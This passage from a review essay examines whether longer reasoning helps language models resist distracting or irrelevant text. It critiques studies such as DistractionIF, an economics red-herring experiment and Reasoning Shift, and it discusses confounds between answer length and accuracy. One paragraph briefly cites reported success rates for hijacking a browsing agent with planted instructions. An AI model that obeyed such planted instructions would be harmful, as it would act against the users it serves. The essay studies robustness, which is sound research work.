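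Training can change the scores. Su and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B on 2,000 new items, all in the single-message layout, and rewarded it according to the share of the five criteria it met.

| Layout | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Task and text in one message | 54.0 | 66.0 |
| Text first, task in a later turn | 63.4 | 66.3 |
| Task in the system prompt | 60.0 | 75.5 |

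The average gain is about 10 points, more than a third of the gap between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, with no change in size or architecture. The model also scored slightly higher on two general instruction-following tests, so training hadn't simply made it worse at following instructions. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the benchmark's style, because the training and test items came from the same process.

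This experiment shows that training affects distraction, but not that training determines whether thinking helps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) has closer evidence on that question, though from a different problem, classifying images altered to fool a model. Longer reasoning made a reasoning-trained model significantly more robust only if the part that processes images had already been trained against such alterations. The researchers compared the same model with and without that training, so differences in size or architecture can't explain the result. The finding fits the idea that thinking helps when a model can already read its input reliably, although altered images differ from irrelevant text.

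### The perplexity analysis

Su and colleagues also tried to explain why larger models follow stray remarks more often. They used perplexity, a measure of how surprising a model finds a text. For a text of *N* tokens, it is

PPL = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ log *P*(token | all earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 4 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

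The researchers took 131 items on which the 235-billion-parameter model had failed completely. For each item, they measured the perplexity of two fixed texts under six dense Qwen3 models. One text was a correct answer written by Gemini 3 Pro, and the other was the distracted answer written by the 235-billion-parameter model. The robustness margin ratio is the distracted answer's perplexity divided by the correct answer's. A high ratio means that the distracted answer is much less predictable under the model than the correct one.

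| Model size | Perplexity of correct answer | Perplexity of distracted answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 5.33 | 11.96 | 2.24 |
| 1.7 billion | 5.98 | 15.27 | 2.55 |
| 4 billion | 4.85 | 8.77 | 1.81 |
| 8 billion | 4.00 | 5.80 | 1.45 |
| 14 billion | 3.37 | 4.46 | 1.32 |
| 32 billion | 2.85 | 3.69 | 1.30 |

Su and colleagues attribute the falling scores to the falling ratio, which they take to mean that larger models can no longer clearly distinguish a distracted answer from a correct one.

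The ratio would probably have fallen anyway. Larger models find nearly all text more predictable, which moves both perplexities, and therefore their ratio, toward 1. As a rough check, if the log-perplexity of the distracted answers had fallen by the same proportion as that of the correct answers, the ratio would have dropped from 2.24 to about 1.66 between the smallest and largest models, which is more than half of the actual fall.

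Another problem is that a Qwen3 model wrote the distracted answers, while a Google model wrote the correct ones. Larger dense models probably write more like the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, so its answers would be closer to what they would generate, whether or not it had been distracted. Measuring the same models on the Qwen3 model's correct answers would have shown how much this matters.

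Both fixed texts were also unlike the models' own answers, which had much lower average perplexities, between 1.5 and 1.8. After the reinforcement learning, the 8-billion-parameter model's ratio rose only from 1.45 to 1.51, while its score in the single-message layout rose by 12 points, so the ratio seems only loosely related to behavior. The analysis also leaves out the mixture-of-experts models and doesn't compare thinking on with thinking off, so it can't explain why thinking helped some models and hurt others.

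### Evidence from newer models

The best evidence for the protective view in recent flagship models also comes from DistractionIF. Su and colleagues tested chat and high-thinking versions of GPT-5.1, and Gemini 3 Pro at low and high thinking levels. They report that more reasoning can also filter out distractions in large models outside the Qwen3 family, though the gains varied and no model ignored the remarks completely. Gemini 3 Pro's scores call for some caution because it also wrote the test items and reference answers.

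No one seems to have published a clear demonstration that a larger thinking budget reduces distraction in the flagship models of late 2026. The closest experiments test related abilities, with mixed results.

*Token Optimization and Context Window Management in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (2026) measured how much Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 improved at judging relevance when the prompt included examples of low-relevance items. If thinking lets a model work out what is irrelevant, the examples should help less as the model thinks more. Claude's gain shrank from 0.078 at the default setting to 0.013 at the maximum, but GPT-5.5's grew from 0.048 to 0.098. Neither trend was statistically significant, and the paper presents the contrast between the models as a hypothesis to test.

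Other results also count against the protective view. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) tested models on questions in which a constraint either applied or had been removed. With thinking on, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek R1 became much more likely to reason as though the removed constraint still applied, and their accuracy on those questions fell to 22% or lower. Raising the thinking budget from 256 tokens to 16,384 barely changed this bias. The questions contained no added distractor, but the models again gave weight to something that no longer mattered.

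Thinking showed no sign of protecting against planted instructions in Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.8 as a web-browsing agent. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* (2026) reports that, with safeguards on, attempts to hijack the agent succeeded 0.5% of the time with thinking and never without it. The gap is too small to show that thinking was harmful.

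Accuracy can also stay flat across budgets because the model doesn't think more when given a larger budget. *ReasonLab* (2026) found that models answering multiple-choice questions used only 7% to 20% of a medium budget. Switching reasoning on raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 12.7 points, while an eightfold increase in the budget added at most 2.1 points for any of the four model families tested. A test of whether more thinking protects a model therefore has to report how many tokens the model used, as well as how many it was allowed.

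## The view that reasoning raises accuracy but leaves the loss from distraction unchanged

Reasoning might help a model solve a problem without helping it ignore a distractor. A reasoning-trained model would then be more accurate than other models, with or without irrelevant text, but adding that text would lower its accuracy just as much. Akimitsu's *Wrong and More Confident*, the August 2026 paper on graduate economics problems, argues for this view and concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection against distraction.

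The experiment is convincing evidence that a red herring lowers the accuracy of nearly every model. Its conclusion about reasoning is less certain, because it depends on the scale used to measure the loss and on a comparison between groups of models that differ in more than reasoning.

### Sixty problems in four versions

Akimitsu used sixty private problems in graduate microeconomics, each with a verified answer and a worked solution. In an invented example of a red herring, a problem asks how much a monopolist will raise its price after a per-unit tax, and the added passage mentions that the firm pays a large annual license fee. The fee is the same however many units the firm sells, so it doesn't affect the most profitable price.

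Each problem has one version with the red herring and one without. Akimitsu posed each version with and without a request to explain the answer. Thirty-eight models answered each of the four resulting prompts five times, always in a fresh conversation without search tools. Akimitsu could score 45,402 of the 45,600 answers.

Comparing versions of the same problem isolates the effect of the passage. The analysis treats the chance of a correct answer as a sum:

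chance of a correct answer = model term + problem term + β₁ × (red herring) + β₂ × (explanation request)

The last two variables are 1 when the prompt includes the feature and 0 when it doesn't. The model term represents a model's general ability, and the problem term represents a problem's difficulty. Both are the same with and without the passage, so subtracting one version's accuracy from the other's cancels them and leaves β₁. Memorization largely cancels too, because a model trained on a problem has a similar advantage on both versions.

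The comparison works only if the added passage leaves the answer unchanged, and many of the rebuilt GSM-NoOp clauses did not meet this condition. The clean versions also contain no neutral filler to match the passage's length, so β₁ includes any effect of the extra length.

### A loss of about twelve points

The red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 points, from about 58.7% to 46.4%, with a 95% interval of 7.6 to 17.6 points. Thirty-seven of the thirty-eight models did worse with it.

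Grading errors are unlikely to explain the loss. xAI's Grok 4.3 graded most of the answers against the verified solutions, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with it on 97.6% of a sample of 2,634. The loss was larger, at 21 points, on answers that a fixed rule could grade.

Akimitsu grouped the models by whether they produced a separate stream of reasoning tokens by default. The last two columns show the results converted to the other scales.

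| Group | Models | Correct without red herring | Correct with it | Points lost | Share of correct answers lost | Error multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% | 1.34 |
| Can reason, but did not in this test | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% | 1.28 |
| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% | 1.25 |

The models that reason by default were more accurate with the red herring than the models with no reasoning mode were without it. They are therefore the better choice for this kind of problem, whether or not reasoning reduces the loss from distraction.

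Asking the models to explain their answers raised accuracy by 6.2 points on average but didn't reduce the loss from the red herring, which gives some support to Akimitsu's view. When the prompt asked for an explanation, the red herring lowered accuracy from 62.2% to 49.1%, a loss of 13 points. The loss without that request must have been about 12 points, since the average over both kinds of prompt was 12.3. Differences between models can't explain this result because every model answered both kinds of prompt. However, a model may settle on an answer before it writes the explanation, which is different from thinking first.

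### What the test leaves open

Akimitsu tested whether reasoning changes the loss from distraction by comparing models that reason by default with two other groups. Models that had a reasoning mode but did not use it lost 1.4 points more than the default reasoners, and models with no reasoning mode lost 2.6 points more. The joint test gave *p* = 0.67, so differences at least this large would appear by chance about two-thirds of the time if the groups' true losses were the same.

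Akimitsu acknowledges that this null result doesn't show that the groups are alike, but the abstract and conclusion are worded less carefully. The difference of 2.6 points has a standard error of 3.0, so its 95% interval runs from 8.7 points more harm for models with no reasoning mode to 3.5 points less. Default reasoners lost 11 points, so models with no reasoning mode would lose about 20 at one end of the interval, which would mean reasoning gives substantial protection, and about 8 at the other, which would mean it is mildly harmful.

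### The answer depends on the scale

The groups lost a similar number of points, but the default reasoners lost a much smaller share of their correct answers, 17% against 31% for the models with no reasoning mode. The default reasoners still had the higher error multiplier, 1.34 against 1.25, because they made fewer errors to begin with.

"No protection" therefore means something different on each scale. For each one, the next table uses the default reasoners' results to show how much the models with no reasoning mode would have lost if the two groups had matched.

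| Measure on which the groups match | Expected loss for models with no reasoning mode |
|---|---|
| Points lost | 11.4 points |
| Share of correct answers lost | 7.6 points |
| Error multiplier | 19.0 points |

These models actually lost 13.9 points, and the interval above puts the plausible range at about 8 to 20. That range includes the losses expected under equal points and equal multipliers but just excludes the loss expected under equal shares. By this rough calculation, the data show no detectable protection when the loss is measured in points, but weak evidence of protection when it is measured as a share. The evidence is weak because the calculation ignores some of the uncertainty and the group has only five models.

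The share is probably the best measure of whether reasoning helps a model resist a distractor, because a distractor can't cause an error on a problem the model would have got wrong anyway. The odds of a correct answer, which treat right and wrong answers symmetrically, fell by 38% for the models that reason by default and 45% for the models with no reasoning mode.

Comparisons between experiments also depend on the scale. CatAttack's average multiplier for DeepSeek R1 is about 1.6, higher than the 1.34 here, but its phrases lowered R1's accuracy by only about one point.

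### How the groups differ

The three groups may differ in developer, size and age as well as in reasoning, because models were not assigned to them at random. All the Claude models in the test are in the middle group, because their thinking mode is off by default. The five models with no reasoning mode are two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash and three Qwen3 models.

The groups also differ less than their names suggest, because a model without a separate reasoning stream can still reason in its visible answer, as the Claude Opus models did. When the prompt didn't ask for an explanation, 58% of the answers that Akimitsu could grade for reasoning still contained some. So the experiment compares models that reason before answering with models that often reason while answering, which could hide some of the benefit of reasoning.

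Among the most accurate models, losses ranged from 2 to 23 points. Across all thirty-eight models, accuracy on clean problems did not correlate with the number of points lost. Claude Sonnet 4 lost the least, although its accuracy was only average. Qwen3.7 Max was the most accurate model overall and among the least affected.

Akimitsu ran every model only at its default setting, so we can't tell from the experiment whether models that reason by default would have done better or worse with a larger reasoning budget. The red herring did not noticeably change how many reasoning tokens these models used.

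### Wrong answers that look right

A wrong answer caused by a red herring usually comes with a coherent argument. When asked for an explanation, the models gave one 93.2% of the time without the red herring and 92.4% with it. The final answer followed from the reasoning in 85.9% of cases without the red herring and 84.6% with it. But the share of answers whose reasoning matched the reference solution fell from 57.9% to 45.9%, almost as much as accuracy did. Checking only that the conclusion follows from the argument would miss most of these errors.

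Akimitsu reports that when a red herring is present, reasoning models change their answers from run to run, while models with no reasoning mode repeat the same wrong answer. This claim rests on a consistency score, which is 1 when a model gives the same answer in all five runs. The red herring lowered the score by 0.015 for models that reason by default and raised it by about 0.017 for models with no reasoning mode. The difference between the two groups is statistically significant, but both changes are tiny.

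The sampling settings might explain part of the contrast. Akimitsu set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens, to zero. OpenAI's reasoning models and DeepSeek R1 don't apply that setting, so their answers could vary more between runs.

### Problems that look easy

The red herring did the most harm on problems the models rated as easy. In separate calls, each model rated the difficulty of every problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. The table groups the results by the rating each model gave the clean version.

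| Rated difficulty | Correct without red herring | Correct with it | Share of correct answers lost | Error multiplier | Never solved without red herring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 66.6% | 49.0% | 26% | 1.53 | 14% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% | 21% | 1.44 | 13% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% | 17% | 1.25 | 20% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38.1% | 32.0% | 16% | 1.10 | 42% |

Unlike the comparison between groups of models, the finding that the red herring does more harm on easier problems holds on every scale, but the size of the difference is less certain. Accuracy fell by about 18 points on the problems rated easiest and 6 on those rated hardest, but the models never solved 42% of the hardest problems even without the red herring, so accuracy on those couldn't fall. The gap is much smaller when harm is measured as the share of correct answers lost, which allows for this. When Akimitsu kept only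 the problems that a model solved at least half the time without the red herring, the link between rated difficulty and harm was half as strong and no longer statistically significant.

The paper's title also relies on the difficulty ratings. Models rated the versions with a red herring 0.18 points easier on the ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.07). Models rated the problems before solving them, so the ratings don't measure how confident they were in their wrong answers.

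### Stable averages that hide changed answers

An average loss can hide how many individual results a distractor changes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models each attempt the same 100 problems with and without a distractor. The distractor makes the first model fail 12 problems it would otherwise have solved. It makes the second model fail 20 it would have solved, but solve 8 it would have failed. Both models lose 12 points, but the distractor changed 28 of the second model's results and 12 of the first's.

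Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, looked for such changes by putting 10,000 tokens of random made-up words, such as "dhnypju" and "wzkco", before questions from four benchmarks. They tested eight models with thinking switched off or, where that was impossible, at the lowest effort setting.

Average accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 points for GPT-5.4 on any benchmark. It changed more for a few other models. DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 5.9 points on a set of factual questions, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on advanced science.

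The average effects were small, but adding the made-up words made some answers wrong and others right. One question asked for 22 / 2 + 9. On the original version, GPT-5.4 first wrote 19, then worked through the sum and corrected itself to 20, but it stayed with 19 when the made-up words were added. Another question asked for the lowest price at which a manufacturer avoids a short-term loss on a saw with $13 in direct costs and $10 in overhead. GPT-5.4 wrongly added the two costs on the original question, but correctly answered $13 when the made-up words came first.

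Two examples could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues therefore sampled 20 answers to each question without the added text and 20 with it, two for each of ten different passages. For each question, they calculated the change in accuracy:

Δᵢ = accuracy on question *i* with the added text − accuracy without it

They then averaged the absolute value of Δᵢ over all the questions, and the drop over the tenth of questions where it was largest. Both averages come out positive even if the text has no effect, because taking absolute values or selecting the worst cases keeps random changes from canceling out.

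The team estimated how much of the result was random by repeatedly drawing mock "with text" and "without text" groups from the answers to the original questions alone. Any difference between these groups is due to sampling, so the team subtracted it from the result. As a second check, they used half of the answers to pick the worst tenth of questions and the other half to measure the drop. The table gives results in percentage points for MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of questions from many academic subjects.

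| Model | Average change | Drop in worst tenth | Expected from sampling alone | Remaining drop | Drop by the second check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 20.6 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 36.8 | 10.6 | 26.2 | 29.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 56.5 | 9.2 | 47.3 | 51.8 |

Sampling noise accounts for about half of GPT-5.5's apparent drop, but much less of the drop for the other two models. The per-question changes were also similar when each model's answers were split into two halves, with an average correlation of 0.73 between the halves on this benchmark. Noise alone would have given a correlation near zero, so the made-up words did change how often the models answered particular questions correctly.

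The affected questions differed from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00, so knowing that a question becomes unreliable for one model doesn't help predict whether it will for another.

These results help interpret the economics experiment. Ten thousand tokens of meaningless text barely changed most models' average scores, while a relevant-looking passage, typically 37 words long, lowered scores by 12 points. The extra length therefore probably doesn't explain much of Akimitsu's loss.

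They also count against the claim that reasoning never reduces the harm. Raising GPT-5.4's effort from none to low sharply reduced both measures of instability. When the team told GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning mode, to think step by step, the remaining drop in the worst tenth fell from 19.7 to 6.4 points on MMLU-Pro and from 11.8 to 7.6 on factual questions. Each comparison is within a single model, which avoids the main weakness of Akimitsu's groups. But raising effort from medium to high did not reduce the drop in the worst tenth for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

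The remaining errors may help explain why the two papers' results differ. At high effort, GPT-5.4 made almost no calculation errors but still sometimes answered a different question from the one asked or applied the wrong rule. A red herring in an economics problem can easily cause those mistakes. Reasoning may therefore correct the slips that meaningless text causes without stopping a model from following a plausible but irrelevant idea. No one has tested this by giving the same models both kinds of text at several effort levels.

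### Tests since August 2026

No one seems to have published a similar comparison using models released since August 2026. The most recent related test, in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, November 2026), covers sixteen older open-weight models with at most 27 billion parameters. Some were trained to reason, and others only to follow instructions.

The models had to follow a chain of four rules, such as "If X then Y", mixed with up to 128 rules about unrelated items. The irrelevant rules lowered accuracy only for some models, and only when there were many such rules. This task may be too easy to show whether reasoning protects against distraction, because the irrelevant rules share no names with the chain and a model can discard them by matching words. An economics red herring is harder to discard because it uses the problem's vocabulary.

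## Does length cause the errors, or does confusion cause both?

Distractors might cause errors by making a model think longer, if the extra thinking itself leads to mistakes. They might instead confuse the model, and the confusion might separately cause both the longer thinking and the mistakes. We would expect long, wrong answers in either case, but turning down the model's effort setting would help only in the first.

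### Whether distractors lengthen thinking

NoisyBench has the most direct evidence that distractors cause both the longer reasoning and the errors. Lee and colleagues found that as distractors became more similar to the question, models used more reasoning tokens on average and accuracy fell. They suggest that a model rereads a similar-looking passage to check whether it is relevant. With longer distractors, by contrast, output was slightly shorter.

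In the economics experiment, red herrings lowered accuracy by 11 points in the seventeen models that reason by default, without making them write more on average. Akimitsu estimates that a red herring reduced these models' reasoning tokens by about 1%, with a 95% interval from roughly 10% fewer to 9% more. Extra length is therefore an unlikely explanation for the lost accuracy, although the average could combine longer thinking on some problems with shorter thinking on others.

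When prompts didn't ask for an explanation, answers across all the models arrived about 12% sooner with the red herring present. When prompts did ask for one, answers arrived about 3% sooner. Most of the speed-up came from models that weren't using a reasoning mode. The five models without one also wrote 13% fewer tokens in total.

In *Reasoning Shift*, irrelevant text made the models' thinking much shorter. Five models each attempted 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, once with the problem alone and once with a long passage of Shakespeare before it.

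| Model | Reasoning tokens, problem alone | Reasoning tokens, with Shakespeare | Change | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28,771 | 16,415 | −43% | 74.5% | 67.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9,240 | 6,252 | −32% | 72.7% | 67.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 24,180 | 11,876 | −51% | 73.8% | 64.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23,090 | 19,879 | −14% | 82.8% | 80.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 29,615 | 23,380 | −21% | 74.8% | 70.8% |

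The researchers also tried putting two problems in one message, or an unrelated problem earlier in the chat. These additions shortened the thinking too, except that Kimi K2 wrote 3% more on the olympiad problems when the unrelated problem came earlier in the chat. On a set of easier math problems, a few hundred irrelevant tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's traces by 18%, and longer insertions halved them.

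The largest reduction in trace length, 74%, occurred when Gemini 3 Flash answered science questions after an earlier chat turn, and its accuracy fell by less than a point. When Shakespeare text preceded the same questions, gpt-oss-120b's traces shrank by 66% and its accuracy fell by 21 points. The amount a trace shrinks therefore poorly predicts how much accuracy falls.

### Why the results differ

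The kind of distractor probably explains much of the disagreement. Shakespeare's text looks nothing like an olympiad problem, and the traces contained only brief remarks that it was irrelevant. A hard negative resembles the question, so a model has to examine it before ruling it out. NoisyBench's results show both tendencies, since thinking got longer as distractors became more similar to the question and slightly shorter as distractors became longer.

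The red herrings fit this explanation less well, because they looked relevant but added no length. They were short, so examining one would take few tokens compared with a graduate-level derivation. The models may also have accepted the passages without much examination. They would then have solved a slightly different problem, which need not take longer, without adding length by writing out doubts. Akimitsu's finding that the wrong answers were about as coherent as usual fits acceptance better than prolonged doubt.

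The effect of irrelevant text on trace length also depends on the task. A model may spend tens of thousands of tokens on an olympiad problem, many of them on rechecking, so irrelevant text can shorten the trace considerably. Counting two fruits takes almost no thinking, so a riddle in the prompt can hardly do anything except lengthen the trace. The Claude models did write longer traces on these counting questions as the number of distractors rose.

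Models also respond differently to identical text (from 14% to 51% in the table). Separating these explanations would require counting tokens for all three kinds of distractor with the same models and problems, which no one seems to have done.

### When thinking gets shorter

A distractor that shortens thinking might lower accuracy by leaving the model too little of it. *Reasoning Shift* examined where Qwen3-32B's thinking got shorter when the prompt included text from Shakespeare. The model used 12% fewer tokens to reach its first candidate answer and 36% fewer after that point, mostly because it skipped checks.

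A follow-up experiment shows that the irrelevant text caused the early stopping. The researchers took traces written with irrelevant text in the prompt, removed the last 64 tokens, and had the model write 64 new ones with different amounts of Shakespeare in front of the problem. The model ended its thinking within those 64 tokens 21% of the time with no Shakespeare, 26% of the time with 128 tokens of it, and 46% of the time with 16,000. The reasoning up to the cut was the same in every condition, so the difference must have come from the prompt.

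Too little thinking doesn't seem to be the main reason for the lost accuracy, though. The researchers trained a small model, Olmo-3-7B, on examples that included irrelevant text, so that its thinking would stay at its usual length.

| Irrelevant text (32,000 tokens) | Change in length before training | Points lost before training | Change in length after training | Points lost after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
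| Shakespeare | −29% | 3.1 | −2% | 2.3 |
| Earlier chat turns | −40% | 5.4 | −9% | 6.3 |

The training restored nearly all of the length, but the model still lost about as much accuracy to the irrelevant text as before. A one-point difference is within the noise on a 500-problem test, but if missing length had caused most of the loss, restoring it should have recovered much more of the accuracy.

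### Confusion as a common cause

One objection to the claim that longer thinking causes errors is that a model's confusion while answering may cause both the longer thinking and the errors. Long answers would then be less accurate than short ones even if length did no harm.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of becoming confused on each attempt at a question. Confused attempts are long and 40% correct, while the rest are short and 98% correct, so overall accuracy is about 86%. An experimenter then samples five answers to each question and ranks them by length, as in the natural design. The longest answer comes from a confused attempt whenever at least one of the five does, and the probability of that is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Accuracy among the longest answers is therefore 0.67 × 40% + 0.33 × 98%, or about 59%.

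| Rank by length | Chance that the attempt is confused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.03% | 98% |
| Second | 0.7% | 98% |
| Third | 6% | 95% |
| Fourth | 26% | 83% |
| Longest | 67% | 59% |

In this example, length has no effect on accuracy, yet accuracy falls by 39 points from the shortest answers to the longest. Ranking answers by length within each question controls for the question's difficulty, but not for differences between attempts at the same question.

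DeepSeek R1's results on the counting questions are similar, with a steep fall in accuracy only in the natural design. The same arithmetic would reproduce its fall from 70% to 30% with five distractors if R1 was confused in half of its attempts and got 29% of those right, but got 71% of the others right. The Claude models' results on the zebra puzzles also fit the objection, since the paper's appendix shows that their accuracy fell with length only in the natural design.

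Gema and colleagues instead suggest that, on the puzzles, models explore without direction when they choose their own reasoning length, and that an explicit budget may make them more careful. That could be true, but the natural design would have shown puzzle accuracy falling as reasoning got longer even if it were false.

Longer thinking can also cause errors by causing confusion. Opus 4 seemed to do this with the two games, where it had the right answer and then became confused because it kept thinking. But if a model is confused from its first few sentences, the later length is only a symptom. To tell these cases apart, we need to know whether the confusion came before or after the extra writing.

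### What requesting a budget rules out

The controlled design avoids the selection problem because Gema and colleagues grouped answers by the budget they requested rather than by actual length. A confused attempt still makes its group's average longer and less accurate, but if confusion occurs at random, it is equally common in every group and can't produce a trend across groups.

The Claude models' accuracy fell as the requested budget grew, so the cause must be something that the request changed. The obvious candidate is the length of the reasoning, but it could also be the wording of the request. If the stronger keywords and larger numbers made the question seem harder than it was, larger budgets would cause more confusion, which would lead to both longer reasoning and more errors.

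Some evidence suggests that a prompt's wording and the length of the reasoning can affect accuracy separately. *Reasoning Shift* includes a test of a prompt asking for maximum effort, with the Shakespeare text still placed before the problems. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy rose from 67.8% to 70.5%, although it wrote 3% fewer reasoning tokens. The same prompt made gpt-oss-120b write 14% more, and its accuracy fell from 64.0% to 61.8%. Each change in accuracy is about ten problems out of 400, so either could be due to chance.

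Gema and colleagues tested the effect of the wording with a milder prompt, called the cautioned setup. They gave the model a budget between 1,024 and 16,384 tokens, dropped the keywords and the demand to use every token, and told the model it didn't need to use the whole budget before answering.

All three Claude models still became less accurate with larger budgets on the questions with probability statements. On the questions with Python code, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 also became less accurate, though Opus 4 declined less than it had under the demanding prompt. Sonnet 3.7's accuracy on the Python questions had declined under the demanding prompt but was now stable. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 also declined less on the grade-prediction task. OpenAI's models behaved much as before.

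The demanding wording therefore can't be the whole cause, but it may have contributed. The smaller declines are hard to interpret because a prompt that lets a model stop early can change both the length of its thinking and how it interprets the question. The cautioned prompt also still included the number, which alone could make a question seem hard.

The Claude results are therefore the best evidence that more thinking can make distraction worse. Confusion does not explain them, and they held when the wording changed substantially. They would be stronger evidence if the prompt had been identical at every length.

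### Comparing long and short answers

Other studies compare long and short answers without assigning the length, so in most of them confusion could explain the length as well as the errors. Lee and colleagues made this kind of comparison on NoisyBench, both without distractors and with hard negatives.

Longer answers to the clean questions were less accurate on BBQ and BBEH-Mini but more accurate on MuSiQue and the retail tasks. With hard negatives, longer answers were less accurate on every dataset and for every model in the analysis. Answers also became longer overall when hard negatives were added.

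The clean baseline shows that the decline isn't just a general property of long answers on these questions. But it doesn't show whether hard negatives make extra thinking harmful or confuse the model on some attempts, making those attempts both long and wrong. In the invented example, a distractor that raised the share of confused attempts from zero to 20% would turn a flat accuracy line into a fall of 39 points.

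A crude way to compare length with accuracy is to sort all the answers to a test by length, without controlling for the difficulty of the problems. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Much Thinking is Enough?* They sampled three answers from each of four models to 150 competition mathematics problems without distractors, then divided each model's 450 answers into tenths by length. The table shows seven of the ten groups for two of the models.

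| Group by length | R1, average words | R1, accuracy | Qwen3-30B-Thinking, average words | Qwen3-30B-Thinking, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (shortest) | 141 | 80.0% | 483 | 93.3% |
| 2nd | 192 | 91.1% | 652 | 100.0% |
| 4th | 322 | 93.3% | 1,674 | 77.8% |
| 6th | 534 | 84.4% | 2,412 | 75.6% |
| 8th | 1,359 | 80.0% | 3,887 | 75.6% |
| 9th | 2,580 | 62.2% | 4,961 | 68.9% |
| 10th (longest) | 4,525 | 44.4% | 8,898 | 84.4% |

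R1's accuracy fell from a peak of 93.3% to 44.4% among its longest answers. Qwen3's accuracy fell from 100% to 68.9%, then recovered to 84.4% in the last group, although Zhai and colleagues call it "essentially flat". Each group has 45 answers, so the recovery amounts to seven more correct answers.

Harder problems take longer and produce more errors, so difficulty alone could account for most of R1's decline in accuracy. Zhai and colleagues take R1's long traces as a sign that the model is struggling.

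The reported cap of 8,192 tokens per answer may also have exaggerated the contrast between the two models. Mathematical text uses more tokens per word than ordinary prose, so many of R1's longest answers may have been cut off before reaching a final answer. Qwen3's longest answers averaged more than 8,192 words, so the cap can't have limited them in the same way.

A study from September 2026 compares answers to the same question. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, sampled many answers to mathematics problems from three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They measured each answer's length relative to the correct answers to its own question:

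z = (length − average length of the correct answers) / standard deviation of the correct answers' lengths

An answer with z = 0 is as long as the average correct answer to that question, and one with z = 2 is unusually long. The researchers grouped the questions by how often the model solved them. Length had little effect on accuracy for questions that the model solved more than 75% of the time or at most 25% of the time. For the questions in between, accuracy peaked at or slightly below the average length of the correct answers and was lower for shorter and longer answers.

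This measure controls for the main effect of difficulty, since no answer counts as long just because its question is hard. Confusion could still cause both the length and the errors, because a confused attempt at a question the model sometimes solves would be unusually long for that question. Part of the pattern is also arithmetic, since accuracy can't vary much with length on questions where the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails.

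The peak near zero may also be partly an artifact of the method. The average and standard deviation are calculated from the correct answers, so correct answers can't lie very far from zero, while wrong answers can lie anywhere. If a question has only four correct answers, none of them can be more than about 1.7 standard deviations from their average, so any answer further out must be wrong. This bias shrinks as the number of correct answers per question grows.

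The result may still help explain why distractors and length seem to interact. Opus 4 almost always solves a counting question about two fruits with little thinking. If adding riddles makes it solve the question only some of the time, the question joins the partly solvable group, where long and short answers differ most in accuracy. The distractor could therefore link length to errors even if length itself does no harm.

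He and colleagues also changed trace length through training, which gave 1 point for a correct answer and subtracted a small amount for length. The 1.7-billion-parameter model's traces became shorter at every level of difficulty, and it became more reliable on many of the questions it had solved 25% to 50% of the time. But the training also rewarded correctness, so the improvement may not have come from shorter thinking. Scores on some questions would also have risen by chance on a second test, because the researchers had grouped the questions by their scores on the first.

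Their final training method offers a better comparison. For each question, it splits the sampled answers into a longer half and a shorter half, and rewards the half that is more accurate. Its best result was 4 points higher than the same reinforcement learning without the length reward, which suggests adjusting length can sometimes help. None of these problems contained distractors.

### Holding the plan fixed

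*Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compares pairs of reasoning traces that follow the same plan and differ only in how many words they use to carry it out. Among ordinary samples from Qwen3-4B, longer traces tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.25). When the plan was held fixed, this relationship nearly disappeared. Across the independently trained reasoning models, the longer versions were only 0.5 percentage points less accurate on a standard mathematics test.

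This is strong evidence that extra words do no harm by themselves, and that the usual correlation between length and errors comes mostly from differences between attempts. The study attributes the correlation to harder and more error-prone attempts, which is what we would expect if confusion causes both the length and the errors.

An experiment that holds the model's plan fixed can't rule out longer thinking as a cause of errors, because it would miss any errors that length causes by changing the plan. In the published trace about the two games, Opus 4 went wrong by dropping one plan and adopting another. A longer trace gives a model more chances to make that kind of switch.

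### Making a model continue

Forcing a model to keep thinking avoids the selection problem, because the experimenter extends every trace instead of picking out the ones that happened to be long. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) did this by prompting models to "Wait & think". Accuracy rose at first, then fell as the thinking grew longer.

Researchers in one study attribute the early gains from longer thinking to more varied answers rather than better reasoning. If a model's answers cluster around a wrong value, more variation will make it give the right one more often, until the answers spread too widely. The researchers got more consistent gains by spending the same number of tokens on several separate traces and taking the most common answer. They tested only mid-sized models and studied reasoning in general rather than distraction.

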